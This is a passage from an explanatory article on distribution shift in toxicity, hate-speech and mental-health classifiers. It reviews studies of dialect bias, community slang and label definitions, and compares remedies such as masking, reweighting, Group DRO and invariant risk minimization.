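Authors can also change what they write about. In *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram*, Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues (2025) used 17.3 million messages from 13 channels to study accounts that reply to ordinary users with propaganda. They trained detectors on messages from 16 August to 18 September 2023 and tested them on messages from the next four weeks. They also measured accuracy on five topics new in the test period, including the Israel–Hamas war and Vladimir Putin's birthday. The training accounts were pro-Russian, so the researchers also tested the detectors on a separate pro-Ukrainian network with different topics and a different style.

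| What the detector used | Later messages | New topics | Other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features, such as length | 83.8% | 88.6% | 80.6% |
| The user's message only | 79.0% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| The reply only | 96.8% | 89.4% | 81.2% |
| The user's message and the reply together | 97.4% | 93.0% | 88.8% |

The detector given only the user's message could learn which subjects attract propaganda, and it failed when the subjects changed. The detector given only the reply lost 15.6 points on the other network, while the one given both messages lost 8.6. According to Kireev and colleagues, the difference arises because the propaganda accounts reuse prepared texts that often don't fit the message they answer, and this mismatch can occur on any topic.

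The labels may favour this explanation, though. When Kireev and colleagues labelled the first accounts by hand, they required both a suspicious username and replies unconnected to the preceding message. This mismatch was part of how they defined propaganda accounts, and they used the same procedure to label the second network. A detector that uses the mismatch should do well wherever accounts are labelled by the same rule. The accounts also copied one another's texts, so the same message could appear in both the training and test data despite the split by time. The new topics are less vulnerable to that problem.

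### When the test data lack a sentence pattern

The search method used to collect a dataset can leave a pattern in its grammar as well as its vocabulary. In 2022, Wiegand and colleagues published a collection of tweets in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women are the subject of a negative verb. *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) trained three simple classifiers on these tweets and tested them on about 800 tweets from a collection with more varied sentences. The table gives average F1 for distinguishing hate against identity groups from everything else.

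| Test | Support vector machine | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 74.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| Varied sentences | 53.2 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Varied sentences, harmless tweets as negatives | 51.8 | 44.1 | 59.9 |
| Varied sentences, only the four original groups | 58.3 | 52.4 | 65.3 |
| Varied sentences, some of the new data in training | 64.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

Scores fell by 15 to 21 points on the new data, and Parent and colleagues tested several explanations. Most of the negative examples in the new data were abuse aimed at something other than an identity group, which the training data didn't contain. Replacing them with harmless tweets helped only Naive Bayes, and only slightly. Keeping only the hateful tweets that targeted the four original groups recovered 1 to 7 points. Adding a fifth of the new data to the training set recovered 11 to 20 points.

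Parent and colleagues conclude that the sentence pattern biased the classifiers. Their last test shows that classifiers can learn the new data, but it doesn't isolate the pattern's effect, because they also learn the new collection's vocabulary, subjects and labelling habits from the added tweets. Parent and colleagues acknowledge that different groups of annotators labelled the collections and probably drew the boundaries between labels differently. A more direct test would change the sentence structure of the original tweets but keep their meaning, or compare new tweets that fit the pattern with those that don't.

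### A representative day on Twitter

Most hate speech datasets contain a far higher proportion of hate speech than social media does. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, 21 September 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries. Three people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

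The study tested public hate-speech classifiers, Google's Perspective API and two prompted language models. It measured average precision, which summarises the share of flagged tweets that are hateful as a classifier flags more tweets. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test cases for specific abilities, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on tweets from the representative day. The best open-source Indonesian classifier scored 90.2% on academic data and 3.5% on that day's tweets.

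Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a share $\pi$ of tweets is hateful and a classifier flags a share $r$ of the hateful tweets and a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

With recall $r = 0.8$ and false positive rate $f = 0.05$, precision is 87% when 30% of tweets are hateful and 10% when 0.7% are, even though the classifier distinguishes hateful tweets from others equally well in both cases. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.7% on the representative day, so an average precision of 9.4% is poor but well above chance. To catch more than 80% of the hate speech with the best public models, people would still have to review at least 10% of all tweets.

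Tonneau and colleagues also found failures that rarity alone doesn't explain. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifiers ranked highest were offensive but not hateful. Political hate was common on Twitter that day but rare in academic datasets. Across the 12 samples, classifiers did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people attacked (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. Some of the samples had few hateful tweets, with counts ranging from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India.

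The two prompted models had only eight billion parameters, and the tests date from August 2024, so current models may do better. But transfer is still a problem. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes progress on unseen kinds of hate speech as limited. *PersonaHate* (November 2026) calls poor transfer between datasets a common failure. One model trained on its synthetic data had F1 scores from 69.4% to 88.7% on four benchmarks.

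### From self-disclosure to diagnosis

In mental-health prediction, a change of context often changes what the label measures. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested three ways to find people with schizophrenia on Twitter: following a schizophrenia charity, writing about one's own diagnosis, and writing about it in a way that clinicians judged genuine. They trained one classifier on each group and its matched controls, and a fourth on diagnosed patients and healthy volunteers. They tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 other volunteers.

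| Training group | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on patients and volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of a charity | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Self-reported diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Self-report judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 |

With only 29 people, an AUC of 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.12, so that classifier may have been performing at chance. The classifier trained on the charity's followers did worse than chance and tended to rank healthy people above patients. Its strongest signs of schizophrenia included "mental health", "help" and "illness", and it treated swearing as a sign of health. These cues fit people who campaign or seek support online. The patients rarely wrote about mental illness, and some of them swore a lot.

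The platform changed along with the label. The first three classifiers were trained on Twitter posts, but 99% of the posts in the patient data came from Facebook. Within that data, the platform also differed between the groups: 83% of the patients provided Facebook posts, compared with 58% of the volunteers. Guessing "patient" for every Facebook user and "healthy" for every Twitter user would be right for 67% of them. The patient classifier's accuracy in cross-validation was 72%, so it may have relied partly on differences between the platforms. Ernala and colleagues found that average word vectors from the two sites were similar, but this doesn't rule out smaller differences that a classifier could use.

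Recent papers interpret such labels more cautiously. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) warns against inferring a diagnosis from forum membership or a self-declaration. In *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat disclosure as something people do online and don't try to predict clinical status from it.

The *Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* has an external test that looks much more encouraging. Classifiers that distinguished mental-health posts from control posts reached an F1 of 99.54% on held-out posts from the training subreddits, and 95.96% on posts from five other subreddits. The new subreddits included r/BPD and r/SocialAnxiety for mental health, and r/travel and r/geopolitics as controls. The channel did change, but a classifier that only recognised the subject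 would still score well. The labels again came from subreddits and self-identification, so the test doesn't contradict the patient results.

Utsa compared Reddit posts with clinical interviews of 35 people, but tested individual features, not the classifier itself. Nine of 12 features, such as the use of "I" and "me", behaved consistently in both settings. If each feature had a 50% chance of behaving consistently, nine or more would do so about 7% of the time. The interviews measured depressive distress, not anxiety.

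### Which comparisons separate the causes?

A classifier can score lower on a new author, channel or platform for reasons other than reliance on a spurious cue. The new labels may follow another definition, the class may be rarer, or people may express it in ways that are harder to detect.

Definitions of hate speech vary a lot. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), Davidson and colleagues separated hate speech from offensive language, while Waseem and Hovy's guidelines counted a racist or sexist slur as a sign of hate. A classifier can transfer well when the definitions match. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found that one trained on Wikipedia's broad "toxic" label recognised 96% of the tweets in Founta and colleagues' similarly broad "abusive" class. *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (2023) concludes that when performance drops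 between two existing datasets, the effect of different definitions can't be separated from the effect of different texts. Separating them would require relabelling the data under a single definition.

Each explanation has a comparison that tests it:

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Different label definitions | Have the same people relabel samples from both datasets under one set of guidelines |
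| Different class proportions | Compare the shares of toxic and harmless texts that the classifier flags, or resample the test data to match the training data |
| A phenomenon that is harder to detect | Train a classifier on part of the new data and test it on the rest |
| A smaller training set after grouping | Compare with a random split that leaves the same amount of training data |
| A spurious cue | Compare texts with and without the cue that have the same label, then edit the cue |

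Changing one thing at a time also helps. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) applies a classifier trained on English tweets to a second dataset in English, French and Arabic. The English part shows the effect of changing the dataset, and the French and Arabic parts add a change of language. Ernala and colleagues' comparison lacks an intermediate step like this, such as a test on enough diagnosed patients who use Twitter.

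The greeting from the two-channel example shows how to combine these comparisons. Suppose a classifier flags 70% of toxic messages and 10% of harmless ones on its own channels, but 69% and 25% on a new channel. Neither share depends directly on how common toxicity is, so rarity doesn't explain the extra false alarms. Members of the new channel then relabel a sample under the original guidelines and confirm that the messages counted as false alarms are harmless.

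The analyst next separates the harmless messages by whether they contain the greeting. The classifier flags 60% of those with it and 10% of those without it. If 30% of harmless messages contain the greeting, these rates give the observed 25%, since $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.25$. All the extra false alarms therefore occur in messages with the greeting. Finally, the analyst makes a counterfactual edit to these messages, replacing the greeting with an ordinary "hello". If their false-alarm rate falls from 60% to about 10%, the greeting caused the extra false alarms.

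## Should community slang be removed, and what do the remedies cost?

Once an analyst has traced false alarms to a slang word, the obvious response is to delete the word from every text and retrain. Whether this harms the classifier depends on the word. An analyst can delete the two-channel greeting without harm, but deleting "bot" would make many toxic messages harder to detect, because in the earlier example it was the only insult in 450 of the 600 toxic messages that contained it.

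Whether to remove slang also depends on where the classifier will run. A moderator who trains and uses it on only one channel can let it rely on local words, because the channel doesn't vary and so can't be a confounder. The greeting would get no weight, and a local insult would keep its proper weight. Dates and prolific authors could still create spurious cues, and the moderator would have to retrain the classifier as the slang changed.

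### What slang contributes

In *A Web of Hate*, Saleem, Dillon and colleagues (2017) kept community language and used it as the training signal. They treated every comment in three hostile subreddits as hateful and a random sample of other Reddit comments as harmless, so nobody had to label the comments. One subreddit was devoted to racism against Black people, and the others were r/FatPeopleHate and r/TheRedPill, which they chose for its hostility to women. They argued that keyword lists miss the contempt such groups often express without slurs, for instance through mock spellings such as "rayciss" for "racist".

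They then tried the classifiers on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, and on two independent web forums. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on Reddit comments selected by keyword. The table gives accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of hostile and random comments.

| Target group | Community-trained, Reddit | Community-trained, Voat | Best keyword-trained, Voat | Community-trained, web forum | Best keyword-trained, web forum |
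|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 81% | 82% | 63% | 82% | 66% |
| Fat people | 79% | 81% | 60% | – | – |
| Women | 81% | 74% | 69% | 77% | 79% |

Community language transferred well between platforms, although the keyword method was slightly better on the forum hostile to women. But the Voat groups had the same names as the Reddit groups, and Reddit had recently banned two of the originals, so some of the same people may have written both sets of comments. The labels also marked community membership rather than hatefulness. A complaint about IP bans counted as hateful if someone posted it in the racist subreddit, so a classifier could score well by recognising the members' jargon and interests.

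When Saleem and colleagues trained classifiers on hostility to one group and tested them on hostility to another, accuracy fell to 51–60%, and they found only 22–41% of the hostile comments. The slang was therefore useful for finding similar communities on other sites, but not for detecting hate in general.

### Telling the classifier where a message was posted

Some words change meaning so much between communities that a classifier needs the community as an input. One slur for transgender people is also car owners' shorthand for "transmission". Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, worked with 39,811 Reddit comments that all contained a slur. Human annotators had judged 51% of them derogatory. The rest included 553 in which members of the targeted group had reclaimed the word. They fine-tuned BERT on the comments with and without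 the subreddit's name attached.

| Share of comments that BERT called derogatory | Comment only | With subreddit name |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Reclaimed | 47.2% | 39.6% |
| Other harmless uses | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Unrelated meanings | 6.3% | 5.1% |

Adding the subreddit's name reduced false alarms without causing the classifier to miss more abuse. The largest improvement, on reclaimed slurs, amounts to about 42 comments. Overall, it corrected 1,364 errors and introduced 1,067 new ones, which raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.3%. Kurrek and colleagues spread each subreddit's comments across all parts of the data, so they did not test the method on unfamiliar communities. Adding the names of the five most similar subreddits, which might help with unfamiliar ones, did not improve the results further.

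This approach can penalise everyone who posts in a particular channel. In the two-channel data, adding the channel as an input to a logistic regression reduces the greeting's weight from 0.87 to zero, because the greeting doesn't help predict the label within either channel. But the channel itself gets a weight of 2.54, which multiplies the odds of "toxic" by almost 13 for every message in A. A developer can avoid this by including the channel during training and then giving every message the same channel value when the classifier is in use. This keeps the greeting's weight at zero and removes the penalty for posting in A, but the classifier can no longer use the channel to interpret ambiguous words.

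### Translating emotes

Ansari and colleagues tried a compromise between keeping channel emotes and deleting them. For each emote, they either added a description from an image-captioning model or used the three site-wide emotes that occur in the most similar contexts. Like the earlier swap of "zorkLUL" for "LUL", the second method keeps the laughter and drops the link to the channel. It also turns many rare laughing emotes from different channels into one common token.

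The researchers turned each message into a vector with the 2024 model Llama-3-8B and trained a random forest on the vectors.

| Emote information | F1, HasanAbi | F1, LolTyler1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Descriptions | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Similar site-wide emotes | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Llama needed this information because it could describe only about a fifth of the two channels' own emotes. Adding the information to a prompt and having Llama label the messages directly helped much less, raising precision by about one percentage point at most. Roughly two thirds of the messages Llama flagged were still harmless.

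Ansari and colleagues used only 500 messages per channel, choosing ones that another toxicity classifier had flagged and favouring those with many emotes. Annotators judged just 7.8% of the HasanAbi messages toxic, or about 39, so detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by 2.6 points. A second test used later messages from the same channels, but the researchers collected them until their own classifier had flagged 200 and passed 200 in each channel, which makes the comparison with other classifiers hard to interpret. They didn't test a third channel. The list of similar emotes came from 2022, the same year as the messages, and would need regular updates because emotes change meaning.

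### False alarms on a group's ordinary speech

The strongest evidence against letting classifiers rely on community language concerns African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compares two sentences with the same meaning. Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, scored "I saw him yesterday" below 10% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of the dialect don't consider the second offensive.

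Sap and colleagues used a word-based model to estimate each tweet's dialect. The estimated probability of African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in Davidson and colleagues' dataset, and 0.35 with "abusive" in Founta and colleagues' dataset. The researchers then trained a small neural network on each dataset and measured how often it wrongly flagged tweets.

| Training data and false label | African American English | White-aligned English |
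|---|---|---|
| Davidson, harmless tweets called "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta, harmless tweets called "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The difference persisted on new data. On tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, the Davidson classifier gave the "offensive" label an average probability of 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. Sap and colleagues interpreted this as bias, assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups. The false-alarm rates don't depend on that assumption, because they cover only tweets that the original annotators had judged harmless.

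Some of the bias came from annotators. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers, 75% of whom described themselves as white, whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. They answered yes 42.5% of the time without further information, 33.1% when told the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1% when prompted to consider the author's likely race. Deleting slang would leave such labels unchanged, and a classifier could still recognise the dialect from its grammar and spelling. Better instructions to annotators would address the cause but would require relabelling the data.

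Newer work suggests the problem persists and extends beyond toxicity. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion classifiers on 875 Los Angeles tweets from 2010 to 2014. SpanEmo, a popular BERT-based model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those with many features of African American English. The false-alarm rate of GPT-based models also more than doubled on the dialect. Profanity and similar features influenced the models more than they influenced annotators who speak the dialect.

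Only those three annotators labelled the dialect tweets in that study, while a larger group labelled the others. This difference probably doesn't explain the result. The dialect speakers tended to find more anger than the other annotators, so a prediction of anger would count as false on fewer tweets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports a similar gap for toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, which on average scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English.

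Other communities face the same problem. Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Suum Cuique*, trained BERT to recognise the usual Reddit language of five ethnic communities. They then showed two members of a community comments that were typical of it but that toxicity classifiers had confidently flagged. Both South Asian judges rejected 60 of 78 flags, including one on a comment about the authenticity of a rice dish, whose writer didn't "fuck with Biryani". Both African American judges rejected 27 of 80 flags and accepted 31. The researchers selected the comments most likely to be false alarms, so these figures are not general error rates.

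A classifier that depends on particular words also misses hostile text that doesn't contain them. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. Google's general moderation service flagged 385 of 400 test sentences about Jewish people, although only half of the 400 were hateful. On the collection those sentences came from, which covers several groups and contains few slurs, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Raising the threshold for flagging text to protect a dialect's speakers from false alarms would therefore also protect them less from abuse.

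Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that newer systems are still poor at separating harmful messages from harmless ones that use similar words. They tested five openly available systems, including two current multilingual ones, in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

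### Masking tokens and capping authors

Masking usernames usually removes little useful information, because a name rarely determines whether a message is toxic. Kurrek and colleagues masked usernames in one of their classifiers but didn't measure the effect. The placeholder that replaces a username can also become a cue, as it did in Ramponi and Tonelli's Twitter data.

Masking slang can remove meaning that the classifier needs. If one marker replaces every emote, "nice aim" followed by a heart and "nice aim" followed by a laughing face become the same message, and the classifier can't distinguish praise from mockery. When Ramponi and Tonelli masked identity terms, they halved false alarms but lost about two points of F1 on other platforms. An alternative is to leave the text alone and penalize changes to a pretrained model during training, as Chew and colleagues did. Their penalty lowered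 performance by less than two points on biased test data, but it can't supply the meaning of an emote that the model never learned.

A cap on posts per author stops one person's habits from dominating a label, but it works only if other authors have written enough. By 2017, the Waseem and Hovy corpus had 1,942 racist tweets, 1,927 of them from one account. A cap of 250 would leave 265 racist tweets, 94% of them still from that account. A cap of 15 would reduce its share to half but leave only 30 racist tweets. In this case, the remedy is to collect racist tweets by other people.

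Arango and colleagues capped the number of tweets per author and added hateful tweets by other authors at the same time, so their results don't show how much the cap contributed.

### Adding posts that contain the word

Sabadin and colleagues describe 2021 tests in which four hate-speech classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs right. They attribute the difference to training data, which contain plenty of harmless swearing but few reclaimed slurs. This suggests adding harmless uses of those slurs to the training set. Dixon and colleagues did the same for words such as "gay" and "muslim" in 2018, and Khalid and colleagues report that it countered the bias.

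Whether the additions should be random posts or only harmless ones depends on how the false link arose. Suppose again that a hate-speech corpus contains 100 football tweets, 90 of them abusive, when only 5% of all football tweets are. In the Waseem and Hovy corpus, about 32% of all tweets are racist or sexist. Adding $x$ random football tweets brings the football share down to that level when

$$\frac{90+0.05x}{100+x} = 0.32$$

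The solution requires people to read and label about 215 random tweets. Random posts work here because the original selection was distorted. They would not fix the problem with the greeting. In channel A, 40% of messages with the greeting really are toxic, so adding more random messages from A would reproduce the false link between the greeting and toxicity.

Adding only harmless messages with the greeting would overcorrect. It would take 1,800 of them to lower the pooled toxic share of messages with the greeting to 20.6%, the share among messages without it. If they all came from A, 21% of A's messages with the greeting would be toxic, compared with 40% of its other messages, so the greeting would become a false sign within A that a message is harmless.

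The added posts can also introduce new spurious cues. If they all come from one month or one website, the classifier may learn to treat that month's news or that website's style as a sign that a post is harmless. Collecting some toxic posts from the same source reduces this risk.

### Reweighting groups

Reweighting suits the greeting better, because it removes the difference between the channels that created the false link. The developer gives each message a weight in the training loss so that every channel has the same toxicity rate. To give both channels the overall rate of 22.5%, the weights are:

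| | Toxic messages | Weight of each | Harmless messages | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 4,000 | 0.56 | 6,000 | 1.29 |
| Channel B | 500 | 4.50 | 9,500 | 0.82 |

After weighting, 22.5% of messages are toxic whether or not they contain the greeting, so the greeting's feature weight is zero. The developer doesn't need to suspect the greeting in advance, and any other token that only marks the channel also loses its weight.

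Reweighting makes the estimates noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 20,000 weighted messages carry about as much information as 14,400 equally weighted ones. Each toxic message from B counts 4.5 times, so a labelling mistake or an odd word in one of them has 4.5 times the influence. If B had no toxic messages, no weights could balance it. Reweighting by channel also doesn't remove the cue from subscriber emotes, which reveal the label within each channel.

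Real groups can be harder to balance, but balancing can improve a classifier's weakest results with only a small loss in average accuracy. When Ravuru and Srivastava balanced suspicious patterns across the two toxicity labels, BERT's accuracy in its worst category rose by almost 13 points and its average accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

Another method, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), chooses the classifier $f$ whose loss $R_g$ is lowest in the group $g$ where it does worst:

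$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f)$$

As Grunenwald and colleagues point out, this requires a group label for every training text. A simpler method, "just train twice", avoids this requirement by training one classifier, then training a second with more weight on the texts the first got wrong. This works if the errors are mostly texts in which a spurious cue points to the wrong label. With toxicity data, some errors will be harmless slang that annotators mislabelled as offensive, and the second round will give those wrong labels more weight.

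### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses differences between groups in another way. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as channels or platforms, and looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the text for which one classifier $w$ is the best possible choice in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\tilde w}R^e(\tilde w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

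Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. A cue that predicts better in one channel than in another breaks the condition, because the weight that minimizes the loss differs between the channels.

The exact problem is too hard to solve in practice, so researchers normally use a version called IRMv1. In this version, $\Phi$ produces the classifier's score directly and $w$ is just a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies every score:

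$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Bigl[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

The second term is large if rescaling all the scores would lower the loss in some environment. The developer sets $\lambda$, which controls how much weight this term gets.

Suppose toxic and harmless messages are equally common, and every message contains one of two emotes, one associated with each label. The emote agrees with the label 70% of the time in one channel and 90% in the other. Ordinary training on both channels fits the 80% average and gives the emotes scores of +1.39 and −1.39. Training on the first channel alone would give ±0.85, and on the second alone ±2.20. With $\lambda = 100$, IRM adds a penalty of 3.8 to the ±1.39 scores' total loss of 1.0. Ignoring the emotes gives a loss of 1.39 and no penalty, so IRM leaves them with almost no weight. An insult that agrees with the label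 80% of the time in both channels incurs no penalty and keeps its full score.

### What the 2026 experiments found

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on three tasks: whether an Amazon book review is helpful, which topic a news article is about, and whether a film plot is a thriller or a romance. They created spurious cues in three ways. For cues produced by the label, they inserted words such as "moon" and "sun" throughout the texts, and these matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They reversed each cue in the out-of-distribution test. The table gives accuracy on that test for ordinary training, then for IRM.

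| Source of the cue | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM produced the gains of 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points mentioned earlier, improving results in all nine settings. It lowered in-distribution performance by 2.2 to 11.7 points because it stopped using cues that still worked on that data.

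The confounding results are less certain than the others. In an appendix table from the search for a good value of $\lambda$, ordinary training outperforms IRM in all 12 confounding comparisons, but the accompanying text describes IRM as consistently better. The table averages over several cue strengths, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The design also favours IRM, because a complete reversal of the cue's correlation with the label is the worst case for ordinary training. A channel's slang is more likely to disappear in a new channel than to predict the opposite label. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, so the results may not apply to a fully fine-tuned model.

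Another of their experiments shows what happens when the cue is absent. They added actors' names to 5% of training reviews, usually pairing Morgan Freeman with praise and Adam Sandler with criticism.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM is 9.7 points better when the name misleads but 4.3 points worse when there is no added name. If every test review had either a misleading name or none, IRM would do better overall only if more than about 31% had a misleading one. With a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 10$, IRM's overall accuracy about matched that of ordinary training, and the loss caused by misleading names fell from 18.6 to 14.6 points.

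### When the environments are real channels

IRM can detect a cue only if the cue's strength differs between environments. If the greeting predicts toxicity equally well in every training channel, IRM can't detect it, even if it will fail in the next channel. In Grunenwald and colleagues' tests, IRM generally did better as the difference between the two environments grew.

The opposite problem is that IRM may reject a useful cue when the label is more common in one channel than in the other. Suppose an insult appears in half of all toxic messages and 5% of harmless ones, in both channels. Because 40% of messages are toxic in A and 5% in B, a message with the insult is toxic 87% of the time in A but only 34% of the time in B. The insult is equally good evidence in both channels, but no single score for it is best in both, so IRM penalises it. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by keeping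 class proportions equal. A developer could do the same by reweighting, but reweighting alone already solves the problem for the greeting. IRM is more useful for cues such as the two emotes, whose link with the label varies even when the labels are balanced.

Earlier studies found that IRM helped little on natural data. Grunenwald and colleagues cite WILDS, a 2021 benchmark by Koh and colleagues, in which IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training when the data came from naturally different sources. Also in 2021, Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on natural language inference, using text genres as the environments, and found limited gains. IRM did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

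The 2026 experiments partly address this gap by using a natural association between gender and profession in online biographies. IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79% across ten pairs of professions. But the researchers still chose the environments, selecting biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one and 80% in the other. They then reversed the association in the test. A developer with a collection of Twitch channels can only hope that existing differences between the channels expose the misleading words. If the developer already knows which cue to vary, reweighting the data or editing the texts may be simpler.
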